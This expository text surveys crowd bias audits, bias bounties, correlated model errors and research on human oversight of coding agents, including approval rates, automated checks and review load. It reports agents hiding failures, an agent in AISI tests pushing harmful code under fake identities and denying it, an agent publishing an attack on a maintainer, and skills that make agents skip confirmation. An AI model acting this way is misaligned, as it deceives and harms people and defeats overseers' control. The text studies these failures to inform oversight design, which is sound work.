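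In *Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2019) asked 90 online workers which facts a program should use to predict reoffending. Some worked alone and others discussed the question in groups of three. Members of more diverse groups agreed more often with the overall majority. Discussion in a diverse group may have brought people closer to a widely acceptable view, but this doesn't show that the view was fair, since the question has no agreed right answer.

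The way an organiser sets up a task can also give a varied crowd a shared bias. A checklist in *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) lists 12 such problems. For example, workers may copy the majority if they can see how others voted, or pay too much attention to whatever stands out on the screen. Hiring workers from more backgrounds wouldn't solve either problem.

### How a bias bounty works

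In a vote, someone who notices a problem that most people miss will usually lose. A bias bounty lets that person correct the model without majority support. Anyone may submit a description of a group that the model performs badly on, along with a better rule for that group. The organisation tests the rule on cases with known answers, and if the improvement is large enough, it pays the submitter and adds the rule to the model.

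Suppose a benefits agency's model makes 200 errors on 2,000 test cases, an error rate of 10%. A claimant from Belfast proposes a rule for people who live near the Irish border, under which the model should ignore a missing return flight if payroll records show them working in Britain or Northern Ireland. The test cases include 100 people who live near the border. The old model gets 40 of these cases wrong, and adding the rule reduces that to 15, so total errors fall by 25 and the error rate falls to 8.75%.

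The agency might accept only patches that reduce the overall error rate by at least 0.5 percentage points. Starting from 10%, it could then accept no more than 20 patches, because the error rate can't fall below zero. It also has to check groups that overlap, because a new rule for people under 25 could harm young people near the border who had benefited from the earlier patch. If it does, the agency should keep the earlier rule for them.

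A bounty relies on evidence instead of agreement, so it can correct a mistake that nearly everyone else makes. But it needs test cases with correct answers. If the agency's records label people who never appealed as ineligible, a rule that wrongly cuts off more of them will look like an improvement. The agency's threshold also puts small groups at a disadvantage. A patch has to remove at least ten errors, so a patch for a group with only eight test cases could never qualify. The agency would need to collect more cases from small groups or judge their patches separately.

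If thousands of people submit rules, some will pass the tests by luck, so the agency should retest the passing rules on cases that nobody has used before.

In 2021, Twitter held an early contest that offered prizes to outsiders who found bias in the software it used to crop photographs. The winning entry showed that the software favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Entrants had to demonstrate a harm but not supply a better rule.

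### A crowd audit of AI agents

A crowd can also help decide which biases to investigate first. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in the everyday decisions AI agents might make for people. They used the American Time Use Survey, which classifies how people spend their days, to generate choices such as whether to fill in the census online. AI agents then played characters of different races, genders or political views, with 20 characters in each group.

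The study kept 506 cases in which the groups' choices differed significantly. In nearly half of these cases, all the characters in at least one group made the same choice, although each had a different background and personality. For example, only 25% of "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while everyone in the other political groups did. All 20 non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a preprinted one.

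The researchers searched for differences and rewrote scenarios that didn't produce one, so the 506 cases can't show how common such bias is. The agents were also acting out a stated identity, not serving a real user whose identity they had guessed.

Next, 500 American adults made 8,010 choices between pairs of cases, each time picking the one they thought needed review more urgently. When different people saw the same pair, they agreed only 52.9% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If every pair divided opinion to the same degree, about 62% of people would have preferred one case and 38% the other.

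Such a weak preference is still useful when there are enough votes, because pooling them reduces the random part of people's disagreement. The researchers used all the choices to score each case's urgency. By these scores, 36 cases were clearly more urgent than average and 34 were clearly less urgent. When the researchers shuffled the choices at random, only about 17 cases stood out.

The crowd also noticed problems that official audits might overlook. It gave high priority to cases from 16 of the survey's 17 areas of daily life, while regulators concentrate on areas such as hiring and education. Participants cared more when a decision had high stakes or when every character in a group made the same choice. The size of the difference between groups, which many formal audits measure, affected their priorities only in cases about politics.

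But some participants dismissed a bias because it matched what they already believed. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, but another thought it fitted how a woman would behave. In another case, male characters called a child's caregivers more often than female ones, and a participant doubted the result because women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure".

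Cases about gender received the lowest priority overall. A case in which all the non-binary characters chose to make their own name tags ranked 276th out of 306, and some participants found it believable. Participants mentioned stereotyping or racism in 21% of their comments on cases about race, but in only 7% of those on cases about gender. Adding more participants of the same kind would make this ranking more precise, but it would still depend just as much on their stereotypes.

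Few participants openly relied on a stereotype in their comments, so the study can't show how much stereotypes affected the ranking. The participants weren't a representative sample either, with 45% calling themselves liberal and 23% conservative. Alexander and colleagues recommend recording disagreements alongside the ranking and including people from the groups concerned. An organisation could go further and investigate any case that several members of the affected group object to, however low the crowd ranks it.

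Asking other companies' models would not have exposed most of these biases. When the researchers ran the 306 cases on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, the groups' choices fell in the same order as before in 92.8% of cases with Gemini and 94.1% with Qwen.

### When everyone consults the same few models

If people in a crowd all ask the same AI models for advice, they may start to make the same mistakes. Spiro studied this risk on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events such as elections and scientific advances. The average correlation of 0.77 between three AI models' errors, mentioned earlier, comes from 568 of the site's questions. By the averaging formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3).

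All three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". Spiro suggests that models from different companies fail together because they learn from much of the same internet text, their makers train them on people's ratings in similar ways, and their basic designs are alike. The three models date from around 2024, and newer ones may be more accurate without being more independent.

Spiro then looked for signs that people had absorbed the models' errors. He found 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and compared the crowd's forecast before that month with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the truth, and so the two movements were hard to separate. To do so, he fitted this equation:

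change in crowd's forecast = β₀ + β₁ × (outcome − old forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − old forecast)

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. β₁ measures the crowd's movement towards the outcome, and β₂ measures any extra movement towards the models' forecast. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, so when the models' forecast was 10 points above the crowd's old one, the crowd moved up by about a quarter of a point more than the outcome alone would explain. The plausible range for β₂ was −0.027 to 0.073, which includes zero.

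This is weak evidence that crowds are safe. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Many Metaculus forecasters are skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than the models', so they had little reason to defer. The larger problem is that Spiro's comparison dates from two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people can have made a habit of consulting it, so the comparison can't show what people do now.

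Laboratory evidence is more worrying, because wrong advice from a machine misled many of the doctors in the experiments described earlier.

The models may also have learned their biases from people. Spiro compared average errors across five topics and found that people's errors before ChatGPT followed a pattern very similar to the models', with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by about 25 points. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT, the opposite of what one would expect if people were copying the models. With only five topics, either result could be due to chance. If the models did inherit people's biases, someone who consults one to check her own judgment may get the same mistake back, stated more confidently.

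A shared adviser can make each member of a crowd more accurate but the crowd as a whole less accurate. Suppose 11 reviewers are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Their majority is right about 99% of the time. Now they all consult a model that is right 90% of the time. Each independently follows it in 60% of cases, whether or not it is right, and otherwise uses their own judgment. Each reviewer is now right 86% of the time, but their majority is right only about 91% of the time.

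| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 86% |
| Majority of 11, when the model is right | 99% | almost 100% |
| Majority of 11, when the model is wrong | 99% | 10% |
| Majority of 11, overall | 99% | 91% |

Each reviewer has good reason to use the model, and a manager who evaluated them individually would encourage it. But the panel now makes about eight times as many errors, nearly all on cases the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong mainly about one group, that group will bear most of the harm.

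Real reviewers share some errors even without the model, so a panel's accuracy would start well below 99% and have less room to fall. An agency could preserve the reviewers' remaining independence by collecting every vote before anyone consults the model. It could then count the model's answer as one more vote, weighted by how often the model has been right about similar cases.

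## Whether human review can keep pace with autonomous agents

A panel can vote before it consults a model only if the decision waits for the vote, and AI agents often act without waiting. If a benefits agency asks an agent to fix a software fault, the agent might read the code, decide on a cause, rewrite six files, run some tests and install the new version before anyone has looked at the first file.

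The chance of a mistake grows with each step in such a chain. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself. It will complete 10 steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but 100 steps only about 37% of the time. Real agents correct some of their mistakes. But if an agent misunderstands the fault at step 3, every later step may follow sensibly from that misunderstanding, and a reviewer who checks only the last step will see nothing odd.

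A bad recommendation does no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent may have deleted records or sent letters before its overseer opens the log. The log may also be too long to read, so the overseer tends to rely on a summary, which the agent usually writes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures or gave reasons that didn't match what had driven their actions.

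### How developers oversee coding agents

Software developers were among the first people to oversee autonomous agents every day. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All 17 used coding agents at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, like the researchers.

Developers did much of the work before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions and listed things the agent must never delete. They then agreed on a plan with it and split the job into small tasks, because small changes are easier to check. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. One developer had found that an agent that went off course didn't recover when corrected, so it was quicker to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

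The developers mostly described reviewing the agent's code afterwards, which was hard because they hadn't written it. One spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to make a change as small as a font size. Asking the agent to fix a fault gave them more to read, since it might also alter other parts of the program.

Developers coped by taking shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan if the plan looked sound, and that the code was correct if it passed its tests, although tests cover only what somebody thought to test. They skimmed summaries for anything odd. On subjects they didn't know, they mostly trusted the agent, which is the riskiest shortcut because nobody is then able to notice a mistake. One developer, who hadn't known the programming language Go a month earlier, had released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit".

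Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Some developers avoided them on important projects, and one approved every line individually. The interviews can't show how many errors developers missed by using the shortcuts. The participants gave their agents fairly small tasks, so people who leave agents running for hours probably find oversight harder.

### What happened to review when output doubled

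*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on review at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed code changes between January 2024 and April 2026.

The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, their preferred estimate of AI's effect was 1.46 times as many changes. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. Reviewers had to handle all the extra changes, whatever the cause.

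The company's volume of changes grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company used AI reviewers to make up most of the difference.

| Share of proposed changes | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

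The number of proposals without human review grew more than their percentage did. For every 100 proposals the company used to receive, it now receives about 310, and the number with no human review has risen from about 11 to about 99, roughly nine times as many. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but it seems unlikely that they found time to read twice as much code with the same care.

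Code quality didn't obviously suffer. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is weak evidence about gradual damage, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. The company was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other firms may see smaller gains.

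*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed AI-written software changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it seems to come from a few very prolific people. Among the heaviest users of agents, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The 50% is a baseline, because the study detected no AI-written changes in early 2024.

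*On Autopilot?* (2026), a separate study of open-source software, found that 79.0% of the accepted changes people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Changes from people with little stake in the code were accepted faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Coding agents can ask a human for permission before each action. Users of Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, and neither did the 95% rate at which Spanish police followed VioGén's recommendations. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to disagree when they have something substantial to judge.

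A quarter of interactive agent sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point started one this way or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

Experience seems to change how people oversee agents. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 study of its users, new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40% for people with at least 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. They had apparently moved from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. The study's text, reprinted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy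 in practice* (2026), notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may simply have changed a setting they disliked. People who found the agent unreliable may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

To test whether human approval catches errors, Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 testers hired through a research company. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

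By Anthropic's figures, adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check missed 116 of the commands, and the testers caught six of those. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's.

Anthropic sells the product it tested and published these results to explain why automated checking would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. The announcement omits how often the check blocked safe commands in the experiment. Even so, people would have to do several times better on their own code before clicking through requests became a dependable safeguard.

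### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

Poor attention may be only part of the problem. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers who let an agent write code get less practice themselves, so they become worse at recognising bad code. They also get bored and approve work they haven't properly read. If the agent's makers use those approvals as training data, the next version may learn to produce what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

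Most of this applies Bainbridge's 1983 argument to agents. The training loop is new and plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility, not something they have measured.

The slogan overstates the evidence of skill loss. That evidence includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration, older research on automation, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people while they wrote essays with an AI's help. Brain activity during a task doesn't show what someone can do afterwards, and writing essays is a different task from overseeing agents. A better test, which Mitchell and colleagues don't report, would follow the same overseers for a year and measure whether they catch fewer planted errors over time.

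The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment happened within a single session, so lost skill can't explain it. It looks like fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which also doesn't fit a simple pattern of decline.

The remedy depends on the cause. Breaks and shorter shifts help a tired reviewer but won't restore a lost skill, which takes practice without the agent. The developer who had just learned Go needed a colleague who already knew it.

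Mitchell and colleagues recommend all of these remedies and several more. An overseer would record her own view before seeing the agent's, and would explicitly confirm any step with serious consequences before the agent takes it. She would review related actions together instead of one at a time. Her employer would plant errors for her to catch, give her a break or retraining if she missed them, and stop rewarding her for volume alone. Mitchell and colleagues drew these ideas from earlier research on people and machines, and they haven't tested them together on people who oversee agents.

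Some of these measures would take little effort. Practicing without agents would take more, but the lost output is bearable. If agents double a developer's output, working without them one day a week reduces it by about 10%. Tracking how quickly reviewers approve things carries a different risk, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

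They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent asks for authority to act partway through a plan. This shows that the new task is harder, but not that people can't learn it. They have a stronger answer to those who expect better training to make oversight unnecessary. Much of that training depends on people's ratings, so it can't correct errors the raters didn't notice.

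### A harmful contribution that people refused

People sometimes stop an agent. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, discovered that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the most serious case, in which an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

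A stranger, computer science student Sinan Can Demir, helped the maintainer. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters story, reports that he came across the code while looking for projects that would improve his job prospects. He posted a warning, and two accounts, both run by the agent, told him he was mistaken. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that Demir began to doubt himself, but then ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with an AI's help and confirmed that he had been right.

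Demir succeeded because he could check the code itself instead of relying on what the agent wrote about it. His experience also shows a weakness in review by crowds, since two opinions that looked independent came from a single source.

We can't estimate from one refusal how often people catch harmful contributions, because nobody knows how many they accept. Demir wasn't an assigned reviewer, and another week he might have looked at a different project. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was "narrow, resting on human vigilance". The case also doesn't show how agents behave in ordinary use, because AISI had given these agents open internet access, switched off some of their safety filters, and had no monitoring designed to watch the tests live.

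### What to do when nobody can read everything

An organisation that can't review every action can ask for approval only of irreversible ones, check a sample, have a machine review actions first, or slow the agents down. To compare these options with an invented example, suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a week, of which 20 are harmful. Of the 200 irreversible actions, 10 are harmful. A reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each action recognises 60% of the harmful ones, but one who clicks through each in 12 seconds recognises only 14%, about the rate in Anthropic's experiment. An automated check flags 89% of harmful actions and 1% of safe ones.

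| Method | Reviewers' hours | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves everything in 12 seconds | 33 | 3 |
| A person approves irreversible actions in 10 minutes | 33 | 6 |
| A person checks 200 random actions afterwards | 33 | 0 |
| A machine checks everything and a person decides on what it flags | 20 | 11 |

Having people approve only irreversible steps stops twice as many harmful actions in the same time as having them approve every step, and the actions stopped are the ones that do lasting damage. Anthropic found that people refuse fewer dangerous commands as requests pile up, which suggests that asking less often would help, although its experiment didn't test this. Deciding which steps are irreversible is hard. Reading a confidential file and posting a routine message are each harmless alone, but an agent that does one after the other may publish the file.

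An agent's instructions can also direct it to act without asking for approval. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) examined 1.53 million "skills", files of instructions that people share and load into their agents. About one in 17 loosens human control, often by having the agent skip confirmation, and most of the skills that loosen control do so unconditionally. These instructions spread mainly through a few widely copied files, so a user may import one without meaning to give up control. The approval step therefore has to be part of the software around the agent, where a skill can't remove it.

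An organisation can make its sample as small as it likes, but sampling reviews actions only after they happen and is bad at finding rare events. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer has to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including a harmful one. Sampling is better for measuring common faults and checking whether other safeguards work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a random sample of the changes that no person had reviewed would have revealed more about their quality than the rate of reversals did. Reviewers should sample whole tasks rather than single actions, or they will miss mistakes that are visible only across a sequence of actions.

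Automated first review does best in the table and has the most direct evidence, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. When its check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system returns to manual approval. Among sessions Anthropic had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't asked for. But users chose which to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

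Escalating flagged actions to a person can undo some of the benefit of flagging them. In the example, the machine flags about 18 of the 20 harmful actions, but the reviewer recognises only 11 of those as harmful and lets the other seven go ahead. The company could keep every flagged action blocked, but then about 100 safe actions a week would fail. It would be better to let a single reviewer release most actions and require a second person's agreement for irreversible ones. For high-stakes changes, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves.

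Slowing the agents down is the only one of these methods that lets people check everything properly, but it greatly reduces how much work gets done. The company in the example would have to cut its agents from 10,000 actions a week to 200. In He and colleagues' case, keeping each reviewer's load at its old level would have limited growth to a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.1, which would have roughly halved the final volume.

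The volunteers who maintain matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, faced a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. They now require each change to have a person behind it who can show that they understand it, as one of the volunteers explains in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). This limits contributions to changes that someone understands, and moves some of the work from the reviewer to the contributor. He also reports that an agent published an attack on his character after he rejected its contribution. He gives no figures on whether the code has improved.

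### When the second machine shares the first one's faults

A machine that reviews another machine's work helps little with mistakes that both machines tend to make. If an agent makes 10 errors and the reviewer catches 89% of them, about one gets through. If five of those errors come from a misunderstanding that both machines share, and the reviewer catches only 10% of those five, about five of the 10 get through, even though the reviewer still catches 89% of the others.

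Two machines are likely to share an error when they come from the same developer or learned from similar data, as with the forecasting models whose errors were strongly correlated. They can also share one if both interpret an ambiguous task the same way, or if one reviews the other's work from its summary alone. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. This is a reasonable check for a slip by one agent, but it doesn't protect against errors caused by information that neither received.

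Different information helps more than a second opinion on the same information. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automated check against synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic then improved the check mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public or private. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were designed to defeat the check, so neither figure is its error rate in normal use.

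A simple program can sometimes supply the missing fact, for example by looking up the parents' payroll record before an agent suspends a family's benefit.
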